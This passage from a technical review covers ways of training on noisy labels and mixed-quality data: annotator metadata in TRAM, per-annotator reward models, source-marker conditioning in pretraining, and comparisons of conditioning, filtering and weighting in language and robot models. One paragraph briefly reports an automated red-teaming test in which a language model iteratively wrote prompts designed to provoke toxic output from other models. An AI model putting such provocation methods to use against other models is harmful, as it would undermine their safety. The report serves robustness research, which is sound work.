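Collier and colleagues' method, TRAM ("transfer and marginalize"), builds on their thought experiment, described earlier, of an annotator who labels at random. If this annotator labels a photograph of a cat "truck", an ordinary network can fit the label only by associating something distinctive in the photograph with trucks, which makes its features worse. A network that also receives the annotator's identity can give every class the same probability whenever the label comes from this annotator. Its prediction then doesn't depend on the features, so training on the wrong label doesn't change them.

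Researchers call metadata such as the annotator's identity privileged information, because it is available in training but not at use. TRAM deals with its absence by giving the network two output layers, or heads:

1. A shared part of the network turns the photograph into features.
2. The first head receives the features and the metadata, and predicts the recorded label.
3. The second head receives only the features, and predicts the same label.
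4. Each head learns from its own loss, but only the first head's loss changes the shared part.
5. At use, the developer discards the first head and takes the second head's prediction.

The second head also trains on the random annotator's labels, but the fourth step prevents it from changing the features to fit them. In its basic form, the second head is a single linear layer with little capacity to memorise individual photographs, so it learns the average label for photographs with similar features. This average still contains the noise, but the correct label can remain by far the most likely. If a tenth of the labels are random choices among ten classes and the rest are correct, the second head should give a clear photograph of a cat a 91% probability of being a cat and a 1% probability of being a truck.

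A more direct way to average is to run the first head with many different annotators' metadata and take the mean. Collier and colleagues tried this with 16,400 sets of metadata per prediction. TRAM was about as accurate, and it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary network.

They tested the claim about features on artificial data. They drew 2,500 points from a sine curve, replaced about 30% of the values with random numbers and trained two networks, only one of which received a flag marking the random values. They then froze the features of both networks and trained a new linear model on each set, without the flag. The model using features from the flagged network fit the true average almost perfectly, and the other was clearly worse. In a classification version, the model using the flagged network's features agreed with the ideal classifier 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.0%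 for the other. Since the final models trained on the same noisy values, the difference must come from the features. This is a good answer to Provodin and colleagues' doubts about whether such a benefit exists, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is on real data.

The gains on real photographs were modest. One test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that crowd workers had relabelled, with each worker's identity, reaction time and experience as metadata. About 79% of the labels were correct, and TRAM raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1%. In the other test, 16 image classifiers and one "annotator" that chose at random relabelled the large ImageNet collection. TRAM raised accuracy there from 71.7% to 72.5%.

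Self-distillation, in which a second network learns from the predictions of the first, reached 70.1% and 72.6% without any metadata. Combining it with TRAM raised these figures to 71.8% and 73.8%, so the metadata added between one and two points.

TRAM has the advantage of not requiring estimates of annotator reliability beforehand. The CIFAR-10H metadata did not include the workers' accuracy, but the trained model inferred reliability from their identities and habits, and made more confident predictions for the more accurate workers.

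Collier and colleagues also found that TRAM's gain shrank when the network was too small to memorise the wrong labels. So TRAM is most useful where weighting examples is least reliable, in large networks trained for many passes over the same labels. Preference training often makes only one pass, so TRAM may help less there.

### When metadata becomes a shortcut

Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) showed in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* that giving the network as much metadata as possible can backfire. They tested TRAM on four sets of relabelled images, using versions with many labelling errors. To make the largest set, ImageNet-PI, they used trained image classifiers to relabel ImageNet and recorded each classifier's confidence, size and overall accuracy as metadata.

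They then replaced the real metadata with three artificial kinds: a flag showing whether the label was correct, the recorded label itself, and the flag combined with the recorded label, which was included only if it was wrong. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Dataset (share of labels correct) | No metadata | Real metadata | Flag | Recorded label | Flag and wrong label |
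|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (35%) | 55.0% | 64.9% | 63.3% | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10N (60%) | 80.6% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 48.9% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100N (60%) | 60.4% | 59.7% | 62.4% | 34.9% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet-PI (16%) | 47.7% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 41.0% | 56.5% |

When the metadata contained the recorded label, the first head copied it. The head reduced its loss quickly without using the photograph, so the shared part of the network learned very little. No developer would include the label on purpose, but detailed metadata can have the same effect by accident. For example, if one annotator labelled only frogs, the head can predict the label from that annotator's identity alone.

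In the last column, the same shortcut helped. The first head could copy only the wrong labels and had to learn the correct ones from the photographs. This worked better than the flag alone on all four datasets. Metadata seems to help partly by giving the network an easy way to memorise wrong labels, as well as by showing which ones are wrong.

In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a unique random vector to the metadata of each example. The vectors contained no information about reliability, but they gave the first head something to memorise other than the photograph. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N, where the real metadata had not helped, and by 0.6 to 1.9 points on the other three datasets. So part of TRAM's benefit does not come from tracing errors to their source.

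The real metadata for CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N failed because it was too coarse. The datasets give annotator identities and labelling times only as averages over batches of images. The results with the flag suggest that records for individual images would have helped.

Without such records, a developer may do better with a method that needs no metadata. Sparse over-parameterization gives each example its own extra parameters, which can absorb a wrong label. It reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10N and 65.3% on CIFAR-100N, about four points more than TRAM with the random vectors. On CIFAR-10H, where the metadata is detailed, it reached only 59.2%, compared with 66.8% for TRAM. Combining the two methods gave the best result on all three datasets.

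The size of each part of the network matters too. A larger first head improved accuracy, because it could use the metadata to memorise more of the mistakes. Enlarging the shared part helped only until the network had enough capacity to memorise the mistakes using the photographs, after which it made less use of the metadata.

A developer can also train a single network to work with or without metadata. *Knockout* (2024) describes this approach. In its test on CIFAR-10H, a placeholder value of −1 replaces all the metadata in a random half of the training examples. To run the trained network without metadata, the developer supplies the placeholder.

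### Reward models that include the annotator

The rationality parameter assumes that everyone ranks responses in the same order, so it cannot represent annotators who have different preferences. Liu and colleagues describe a richer model, by Lee and colleagues, in which the ranking itself depends on the annotator:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x, v) = σ(vᵀΘ[φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)]).

Here φ is a list of numbers that a language model produces to describe a response, v contains information about the annotator, and the matrix Θ converts that information into a weight for each number in φ.

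Suppose φ measures only brevity and detail, and one response scores 1 point higher than the other on brevity but 1 point lower on detail. An annotator who gives brevity a weight of 2 and detail a weight of 1 scores it 1 point higher overall and prefers it 73% of the time. An annotator with the opposite weights prefers it 27% of the time. A reward model trained on a pool of equal numbers of their judgements would learn that each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, although both people have clear and predictable preferences.

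Real descriptions of responses are much longer. With 4,096 numbers per response and 1,000 annotators, separate weights for each annotator would require about four million parameters, far too many to estimate from a few dozen comparisons per annotator. The model therefore uses a low-rank Θ, so each annotator's weights are a mixture of a few shared patterns. With five patterns, it needs about 25,000 parameters.

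*PrefMoE* (2026) shows how pooling can fail as annotators become more varied. Its test on simulated control tasks raised the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of preference pairs fixed. With 10 annotators, a reward model with a single encoder did about as well as one that routes different patterns of preference to different sub-networks. With 100, the single-encoder model did much worse than the routed one. A method that filters out corrupted labels also declined, because most of the new conflicts were differences of preference rather than corruption.

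A simpler approach leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores for each person. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) does this for PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Some rate generously, others harshly, and some use only a small part of the scale. For each person, the method fits a straight line that predicts that person's ratings from the reward model's scores.

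A line based on a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method moves it towards the average line for everyone. The person's own estimate gets a weight of

τ²/(τ² + V),

where τ² measures how much people really differ and V how uncertain the person's own estimate is. If the average slope is 6, a person's own slope is 10 and τ² is 4, then the method uses a slope of 7 when V is 12 and 9.2 when V is 1. More ratings reduce V and bring the line closer to the person's own.

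Across 1,394 people, the typical error in predicting held-out ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with the combined method. Most of the improvement came from learning how generously each person rates, and it appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores.

After the adjustment, the model still picked the response that a person preferred 68.3% of the time, because a straight line with a positive slope changes the scores but not their order. The method can help where the size of a score matters, as in reinforcement learning, but it cannot represent two people who rank the same responses differently. How well it works also depends on the underlying reward model. In tests on another dataset, it made predictions worse for two of three models from the Llama family.

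### Annotators not seen in training

A model that identifies annotators by number cannot tailor its predictions to a new annotator. In Raj's method, a person with no ratings gets the average line. The PRISM analysis included only people with at least six ratings, so even this light form of personalisation requires some data from each person.

Demographic information is a poor substitute. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English could predict a person's line. After correcting for the number of combinations tested, Raj found only one relationship, between gender and generosity, which explained 1.8% of the variation. This result applies only to how people use a rating scale.

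The alternative is to collect a few judgements from the new person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) includes these in the model's input. The model learns from many people with different preferences, then has to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons, without further training. It is conditioned on evidence of what the person likes instead of on their identity, and anyone willing to answer a few questions can provide that evidence.

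A developer who wants a single chatbot for everyone would have to choose a training target even with a perfect model of every annotator. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets, including an average over everyone, the preferences of one group, a separate target for each person and a compromise that is robust to disagreement. Conditioning preserves the information needed to choose among them. Plain training implicitly favours whoever supplied the most labels.

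### Marking the source of a text

A developer can write metadata into a language model's training text, so the model needs no second head for it. Korbak and colleagues' "good" and "bad" markers are control tokens of this kind. Quality scores take work to produce, but most web text already comes with the address of its page, which is a clue to its quality and style.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) uses this clue in a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line giving its website's domain name, such as wikipedia.org. The model learns to predict the document but not the line. For the last 10%, known as the cooldown, the documents appear without the line so that the model learns to work without it.

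The main test used a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7% |
| Standard, on the best 70% of a larger pool | 160 billion | 56.0% |
| Standard | 240 billion | 56.7% |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7% |
| MeCo, with a suitable address at use | 160 billion | 57.2% |

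MeCo matched the standard model with 33% less data and computation. It also improved the average score for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and for models trained on two other collections of web text. Scores rose by 5.2 points on one set of science questions but fell on three of the ten benchmarks. Gao, Wettig and colleagues trained only one model per setting, although they expect the variation between runs to be small. The comparison with filtering is also weak, because the whole collection had already been selected with the same quality classifier.

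Without the cooldown, a model that had always seen an address in training scored only 50.3% when tested without one, well below the standard model. Mixing 10% unmarked documents into the whole of training gave 56.4%, nearly as good as saving them for the end. Models that must work without metadata evidently need some training without it. The guidance formula described earlier also requires this training, because it compares the model's predictions with and without the condition.

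Users can still supply an address after the cooldown. On common-sense questions without worked examples, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive content. Supplying Wikipedia's address made the model's output less toxic. The address does not have to be real. The 57.2% in the table came from invented addresses that suited each benchmark, such as one for a fact-quiz site.

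When Gao, Wettig and colleagues replaced every website's name with a random string, the model's average score was still 56.7%. It was enough to show the model which documents came from the same website, without indicating which websites were good. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that grouping the documents may help it organise what it learns, but they could not tell which.

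Developers have begun to use such markers in large models. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training example begins with a line giving its type (such as code, book or web page), language, subject area and source. The model initially learned to predict this line too, but after about 3.8 trillion tokens StepFun removed it from the loss, reasoning that the model had learned to use it by then.

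The line contains no quality score. StepFun sorts web documents into five quality levels and discards the lowest two, so it filters out the worst text and conditions on the source of the rest. StepFun added the line because of earlier research on metadata, so the model's strong benchmark results are not separate evidence that the line helps.

### How detailed the metadata must be

Quality scores can also speed up training, but apparently only if they are detailed. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. An automatic rater had scored each page from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the collection included only pages whose score rounded to 3 or more. The researchers put either the rounded score or a two-digit version before each page, and left it out at random 10% of the time.

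With the two-digit scores, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. The rounded scores made no noticeable difference. Full web addresses did as well as the two-digit scores, and free-form subject labels written by a language model saved 20 billion tokens.

These savings correspond to small differences in performance. After 100 billion tokens, the average over nine benchmarks was 46.7% for the standard model, 46.6% with rounded scores, 47.3% with two-digit scores and 47.7% with full addresses. Benchmark scores improve slowly late in training, so a gain of half a point can take many billions of extra tokens.

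Fan and colleagues conclude that detail makes metadata useful. After filtering, the rounded score has only three values, while the two-digit score has 26, from 25 to 50. But the number of values cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers also tried a fixed set of subject and format labels with 576 possible combinations, and these had no effect.

Another result casts doubt on how much the quality information contributes. A model trained with the same five blank tokens before almost every document, which carried no information about the documents, reached 47.1%, achieving two-thirds of the gain from the two-digit scores. The researchers found that the model attended to the blank tokens differently for good and poor documents, so it may have inferred quality without being given a score. Even then, most of the benefit would be available without a quality score.

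The results of this study show that quality scores can help a model learn. The benchmarks also did not test whether the model could produce better text when asked for high quality, because the metadata field was empty during evaluation.

Here too, more metadata brought no lasting gain. Giving the model both the address and the two-digit score sped up early training, but by the end the model was no better than one trained without metadata. Full addresses also allowed a mild version of the shortcut that caused problems in TRAM. The end of an address often summarises the page, so the model could lower its loss by copying words from it. Fan and colleagues think this explains why addresses reduced the training loss unusually fast, while other useful metadata did not.

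### Why short prompts can suffer

A model that is always given the source of a text during training is under less pressure to learn to recognise it. When the model is later given only a short prompt, it may struggle to infer what kind of text should follow. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa et al., 2025) examined this problem using artificial languages with fully controlled rules.

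The researchers built sentences in five stages, choosing between two sets of rules at each stage, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The metadata showed the choices made at the first stage, the first three stages or all five, and it appeared in a random half of the training sentences. They then gave each model the beginning of a sentence without metadata and checked whether it could complete it grammatically.

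| Stages revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given five tokens, the models trained with detailed metadata almost always failed. Given ten or more, the model that learned from three stages did better than the one without metadata. Full metadata gave no clear advantage at any length.

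Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the task in two. Write j for the metadata. Without it, the model's prediction is an average,

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) p(j | x).

Conditioning makes the first factor easier to learn, because the model trains on sentences whose grammar it has been given. But it weakens the second factor, the ability to infer the grammar from the prompt. When the prompt is long, the grammar is easy to infer and the gain in the first factor outweighs this loss, but the weaker inference shows when the prompt is short. When the researchers tried to read the grammar from the models' internal representations of the first five tokens, accuracy was close to chance for models trained with three or five stages of metadata.

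The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A model that cannot infer the grammar from five tokens should also predict the next token less well, but the average loss at that position was almost identical for all four models, at 0.887. This is hard to reconcile with a drop from 81% to zero in grammatical completions. A developer who monitored only the training loss would not notice the problem.

The grammar study used small models of an artificial language, whereas the source of real text is often clear within a few words. Unlike MeCo, it also had no final phase without metadata, although half of its training sentences were unmarked throughout. However, MeCo's main benchmark results come from prompts with five worked examples each, which give the model plenty of context, so they would not show a weakness on short prompts.

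The risk is smaller if metadata will be available when the model is used. In the grammar study, supplying it then reduced the loss substantially. *MAPLE* (2026) reports the same for real text marked with its place of origin. Its models predicted text from each continent best when they had the metadata during both training and use. A developer who cannot count on users supplying metadata should choose metadata that the model could infer from a typical prompt, and test the model on short prompts before relying on its benchmark scores.

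## What direct comparisons have found

Most results so far come from studies that compared a single strategy with ordinary training. In the exceptions, Driss and colleagues' learned weights did better than selection on preference pairs, and MeCo did slightly better than a quality filter on web text. Neither study tested all three strategies.

The experiments below come closer to a full comparison, but their results for conditioning differ. Conditioning did very well in a language model and in a large robot model. In a set of simulated robot tasks, it was only slightly better than filtering or weighting until the researchers changed how the model used the quality label.

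### Markers, filters and weights in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues compared all three strategies in 2023, using language models that are tiny by current standards, each with 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They trained separate models for three goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as names and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. The toxicity classifier described earlier estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. For the other two goals, a program counted the pieces of personal information or style violations per character.

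The comparison included two kinds of weighting, both from reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the loss on a sentence by exp(R/T), where R is the sentence's score. The score is zero for a harmless sentence and negative for a bad one, and a smaller T makes it matter more. Advantage-weighted regression uses exp((R − V)/T), where V is the score the model predicts at that point in the text. The advantage, R − V, measures how much better the sentence is than predicted. In a thread of insults where the model predicts a score of −0.6, a sentence that scores −0.4 has an advantage of 0.2. With T = 1, its weight is 0.67 under the first formula and 1.22 under the second.

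The researchers generated 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with the same programs. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditioned one, a reduction of more than 90%. Conditioning also had the best score for personal information, with filtering second. Filtering had the best score for code style. Both kinds of weighting improved the scores only slightly.

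Conditioning cost little in general ability. By one measure, how well a model predicted text written by the much larger GPT-3, filtering paid the highest price of any method on personal information and code. The researchers also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight tests of language understanding, with these average scores:

| Pretraining | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
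|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditioning | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Advantage weighting | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward weighting | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network of the same design without pretraining scored 53.4, so reward weighting on toxicity lost most of the benefit of pretraining. Conditioning's good results did not extend to programming problems. Only filtering matched ordinary training when each model had 100 attempts at a problem, and conditioning did no better than weighting.

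The researchers also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output, building on the most successful prompts over ten rounds. The worst prompt it found for the ordinary model produced an average toxicity score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditioned model. Conditioning and filtering were the most robust methods overall, but every model's scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

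Conditioning worked partly because of how the researchers generated text. Almost every sentence in training followed a marker, so the model also learned to predict markers and could have produced a "bad" one halfway through a text. The researchers prevented this by setting that marker's probability to zero. Starting early also helped. The score for personal information fell to 0.0013 with markers throughout pretraining, compared with 0.0018 when they were added only for the second half and 0.0023 when they were added only for the last tenth.

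The comparison with filtering was somewhat uneven, because the filter removed whole documents while the markers applied to single sentences. In the toxicity experiment, the filter removed any document with an average score above 0.00078, so one sentence with a score of 0.05 was enough to remove a document of 50 sentences, even if the other 49 scored zero. Conditioning would mark that sentence "bad" and still train the model on the rest as good text. Korbak and colleagues found that markers worked substantially better on sentences than on whole documents, so some of the lead over filtering may come from the finer scoring. They did not test a filter that removed single sentences.

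The weighting was also very mild. For toxicity, T was 1, so even a sentence that was certainly toxic had 37% of the influence of a harmless one. For personal information, reward weighting used T = 10, which gave a 50-character sentence containing one name a weight of 0.998, almost the same as the weight of 1 it would have in ordinary training. The researchers chose T by comparing results, so stronger weights may have caused other problems. Still, the experiment is only weak evidence against weighting in general.

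The weights may also not have caused the low scores in the toxicity column. Both weighted models in that column used batches 16 times as large as the others, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. On personal information, advantage weighting used batches of the usual size and scored slightly higher than ordinary training.

The conditioned models used a narrower range of words than the ordinary ones. Filtering also narrowed the range, but less so, and neither method made the text badly repetitive.

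*Introspective X Training* (2026) describes a newer test that avoids the mismatch between documents and sentences. Its models trained on quality-tagged text from only the top tier, the top two tiers or the top three. Since the filtered text kept its tags, the models differed only in how much lower-quality text they trained on. Including the lower tiers improved performance at every amount of computation, and the benefit grew with computation. The test measured performance on a target domain, so its results may not apply to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability.

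### Folding laundry with and without quality labels

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested conditioning in a robot model with about 5 billion parameters. The training data included human demonstrations, recordings of earlier models and many failed attempts. The instruction for each recording could also include the recording's length, a quality grade from 1 to 5 and a note of whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. People supplied the grades and marked the mistakes. During training, the researchers left out all the metadata 15% of the time so that the model could also work without it.

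When using the trained model, they always asked for grade 5, no mistakes, and a length at the 15th percentile of the recordings for that task.

Their controlled experiment used one task, in which the robot took a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, folded it and stacked it. The researchers ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained eight models from scratch, with and without metadata, on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the demonstrations.

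Performance with metadata kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the data's average quality fell, whereas adding the poorer demonstrations without metadata could make the model worse. Filtering was therefore useful for a model trained without information about how careful the folding was, but it would have limited a model trained with it.

The researchers also trained the full model without metadata and compared the two versions on laundry, espresso-making and box assembly. The version with metadata did better on every task, and the difference was largest in successes per hour. One would expect this, because the instruction specifies a fast attempt, while a model without metadata learns the mixture of speeds in its data.

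These experiments did not include weighting, and the only one that varied the amount of data was limited to a single task. They also don't show which part of the metadata helped. The metadata included length, which is an exact measurement, and a grade, which is someone's opinion, and the model may have relied much more on one than on the other.

Amin and colleagues had already compared conditioning with weighting on the same laundry task. They trained a value function, a network that predicts how many steps remain until the robot succeeds, and used it to estimate each action's advantage. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the average action of the policy, the model that chooses the robot's actions, in the same situation. They labeled each action "positive" or "negative" based on its estimated advantage, but always labeled human corrections positive.

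A robot conditioned on advantage labels and asked for positive actions folded far more items per hour than one trained on the same laundry data with advantage-weighted regression. The weighted robot had a reasonable success rate but worked slowly. However, the conditioned model had seen advantage labels throughout its pretraining, while the weighted one started from a model that had never seen them.

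One possible reason for the difference is that strong weighting wastes data. Suppose the advantages follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the weights are exp(A/T), where A is the advantage. The weighted data is then as informative as a fraction exp(−s²/T²) of the same data with equal weights. This fraction is 37% at T = s and less than 2% at T = s/2. A developer can raise T to keep more of the data, but the weights then become too mild to change much.

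### Twenty-six simulated robot tasks

The fairest comparison is in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, where Zhou and Levine tested all three strategies on 26 simulated tasks. Twenty came from OGBench, where the recorded robot pursues random goals, so many of its actions are poor for the task being tested. The other six came from OCBench, which Park and Levine (2026) designed in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* to reproduce the properties of human demonstrations. Most of the recorded actions in OCBench are nearly optimal.

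Every method used the same value function, so differences in the quality estimates cannot explain the results. The methods used the estimates as follows:

- Filtering kept only actions with a positive advantage.
- Weighting multiplied the loss on each action by exp(A/T), up to a ceiling of 100.
- Plain conditioning gave the policy the advantage of each action as a number. At use, it asked for an advantage one standard deviation above the average in the data.

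The table shows success rates averaged over ten training runs. The last column is Zhou and Levine's own method, a modified form of conditioning.

| Tasks | Filtering | Weighting | Plain conditioning | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube (5 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.9% | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| Two cubes (5) | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Scene (5) | 89.9% | 84.7% | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| 3 × 3 puzzle (5) | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 79.3% |
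| One block (1) | 75.1% | 61.6% | 73.5% | 95.9% |
| Two blocks (2) | 55.4% | 35.4% | 61.8% | 91.4% |
| Chamber (3) | 48.7% | 39.5% | 46.3% | 73.3% |
| All 26 | 45.1% | 43.5% | 49.2% | 70.8% |

Plain conditioning did slightly better overall than filtering and weighting. On the one-cube tasks it beat filtering by 16 points, much more than the variation between runs, but the two were about equal on the scene, one-block and chamber tasks. All three methods almost always failed on the two-cube tasks and the puzzle.

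Advantage Guidance did far better. It also beat EDP, which trains the policy directly to choose actions the value function rates highly and averaged 62.4%. Advantage Guidance clearly failed on only one task, a scene task where it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 80% for plain conditioning.

Zhou and Levine tuned some methods more than others. They chose the strength of Advantage Guidance from seven or eight values and the T for weighting from three or four. Plain conditioning had only one setting on the OCBench tasks, and the filter always used a threshold of zero, although a stricter one might have worked better. But uneven tuning could hardly explain a gap as large as the one on the puzzle, where Advantage Guidance succeeded 79% of the time and the others no more than 3%.

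### Why the policy ignored its label

Zhou and Levine found that the advantage had little effect on the plain conditioned policy. When they replaced the true advantages with random numbers, the updates to the network hardly changed. Requesting a very high advantage instead of a very low one changed the actions less than half as much as changing the random noise from which the policy generates each action. On the OGBench tasks, changing the requested advantage had practically no effect on the success rate. A transformer with more than twice as many parameters did no better.

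A network learns to use an input only if doing so lowers its loss. In the earlier example of 100 answers, A made up 80% of the good answers and 30% of the poor ones. Knowing the rating lowers the average loss from 0.67 to 0.59, so training clearly favors using it. If A made up 42% of the good answers and 39.5% of the poor ones, knowing the rating would lower the loss by only 0.0002, so a network could ignore it with almost no increase in loss.

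Robot data adds another difficulty, because each exact situation usually occurs only once, with one recorded action. The network can therefore learn to reproduce that action from the situation alone, and it has little chance to learn how better and worse actions in the same situation differ.

A policy that ignores its label is close to plain imitation, so the 4-point lead over filtering is poor evidence that conditioning on the advantage helped. The lead more likely comes from training on all of the data.

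### Asking for a level or for the best

Even a policy that followed its label perfectly would have another problem. If a developer asks for an advantage of 1, the policy should avoid actions with an advantage of 2 as well as those with an advantage of 0. The guidance formula described earlier, which strengthens a condition by a power w, does not solve this. With a numerical label, it gives each action a probability proportional to

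(its share in the data) × exp(−w(y − A)²/(2σ²)),

where y is the requested advantage, A is the action's own advantage and σ is the amount of random error in the labels. Increasing w brings the policy closer to the requested level, not to the best action.

Zhou and Levine's solution, contrastive guidance, uses a high request y₊ and a low request y₋ together. It multiplies each action's share in the data by

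[p(action | y₊) / p(action | y₋)]^w.

The squared terms cancel, which leaves exp(w(y₊ − y₋)A/σ²). This always increases with the advantage, so the best action gains the most. In the table, three actions with advantages of 0, 1 and 2 are equally common in the data, and σ is 1.

| Request | Advantage 0 | Advantage 1 | Advantage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1, with w = 1 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
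| 1, with w = 4 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| 3, with w = 1 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 1 against −1, with w = 0.5 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 1 against −1, with w = 1 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

A request for 3 would also favour the best action. But if the training data contains few or no labels that high, the network has to extrapolate, and we can't rely on the theoretical 81%. Zhou and Levine saw this with single requests to their improved policy, whose success rates on the OCBench tasks and the puzzle fell sharply when the requested advantage was high. Contrastive guidance can favour the best actions while keeping both requests within the range of the training data.

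The contrast only works if the policy responds to the label, so they also changed the training. The complete method works as follows:

1. Train a network to imitate all of the recorded actions, without labels.
2. For each recorded situation, draw seven more actions from this network and have the value function score all eight.
3. Rescale the eight advantages so that each label shows how good an action is compared with the others in that situation.
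4. Train a second network to predict only the correction that turns plain imitation into an action with the given advantage.
5. At use, calculate the corrections for +1 and −1, multiply the difference by w and add it to the output of the first network.

The extra actions in step 2 help the policy learn how better and worse actions differ in the same situation. The separate network in step 4 has to use the advantage because the first network already handles everything that does not depend on it. Each change made the policy more responsive and raised its success rate. Contrastive guidance did about as well as a single well-chosen request on OGBench and much better on OCBench. Making w too large usually reduced performance.

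In theory, Advantage Guidance and advantage-weighted regression have the same target, the recorded behaviour multiplied by exp(A/T), where T = σ²/[w(y₊ − y₋)] for Advantage Guidance. Yet Advantage Guidance averaged 70.8% and advantage-weighted regression averaged 43.5%. Advantage-weighted regression learns only from the recorded actions that still count after weighting. Advantage Guidance learns from every action at full weight, and the developer can adjust the strength of the guidance afterwards.

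Advantage Guidance also learns from seven extra actions per situation that the filtered and weighted policies were not trained on, so some of its gain may come from the additional data. A developer can also use the value function to filter actions while the robot is running, by drawing several from a plain imitation policy and carrying out the one with the highest score. With enough candidates, this did slightly better than Advantage Guidance on OGBench but took much more computation. On OCBench, Advantage Guidance was clearly better with any number of candidates tested.

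*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* takes a simpler approach, applying guidance to a yes-or-no label that marks an action as good if its advantage is at least zero. Stronger guidance improved the results, although in theory it should make no difference. The label multiplies each good action's probability by 1 and every other action's by 0, and stronger guidance only raises these factors to a higher power, which leaves them unchanged.

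In Zhou and Levine's tests, this method averaged 50.7%, about six points more than filtering with nearly the same rule. They say it scored below Advantage Guidance partly because a yes-or-no label discards information about how good each action is. Amin and colleagues, who also used such labels, warn that strong guidance can make a robot's movements too aggressive, and they preferred to adjust the threshold for a positive label.

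### Why the results differ

The labels that worked well described something easy to see in the output. A toxic sentence contains different words from a polite one, so a toxicity marker helps the model predict many of those words. A slow attempt at folding a shirt looks different from a fast one. In the simulated tasks, however, the label was an estimate of how much one short movement would improve the robot's chances of success, and two movements with different labels could look almost the same.

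The choice of quality score can matter more than the choice of strategy. Zhou and Levine also conditioned a policy on the expected return, the total future reward, instead of the advantage. It averaged a success rate of 11.3%, compared with 49.2% for plain conditioning on the advantage. This is probably because the return depends mostly on how close the robot already is to finishing. At the start of a long task, even the best action has a low expected return, so no action can meet a request for a high one. The advantage avoids much of this problem because it compares actions within the same situation. Rescaling it separately for each situation, as in step 3, also worked better than rescaling it over the whole dataset.

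The successful experiments also made requests that matched examples in the training data. Korbak and colleagues asked for sentences marked "good", which were part of the training text. Ai and colleagues asked for the highest grade that their annotators used and a speed that about 15% of the recordings matched or exceeded. A combination of requests can be rare even when each one is common. For example, if speed and quality were unrelated, and 15% of recordings were fast enough and 20% had the top grade, only 3% would have both. Ai and colleagues say the two often go together, which makes the combined request safer.

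Model size may also matter. The plain conditioned policy in the simulations had about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 124 million for Korbak and colleagues' models and 5 billion for the laundry robot. This fits the earlier point that conditioning may require a larger model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studied ordinary training without quality labels, found that unfiltered web text beat filtered text only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Korbak and colleagues' models were about 40 times smaller than the laundry robot's and still responded strongly to their markers, while the larger transformer in the simulations did not help. That transformer also had a different design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

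The researchers also measured success differently. Korbak and colleagues judged text with the same programs that had produced the labels, so a model that followed its markers would almost automatically score well. In the robot experiments, the requested behaviour also had to complete the task, so a robot could produce exactly the advantage it was asked for and still fail if the value function was wrong.

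Before relying on a conditioned model, developers can check whether it uses its labels. They can shuffle the labels on a held-out set and see whether the loss rises, or request several quality levels and compare the outputs' scores. If neither test shows a difference, the model is not using the labels.

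## Whether poor data is worth training on

Filtering makes sense if training on poor examples harms a model more than it helps. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on web text, where they can train language models of many sizes on the same pages with and without a filter. These results may not apply to wrong labels, which are a different problem from badly written web pages.

### Filtered and unfiltered web text

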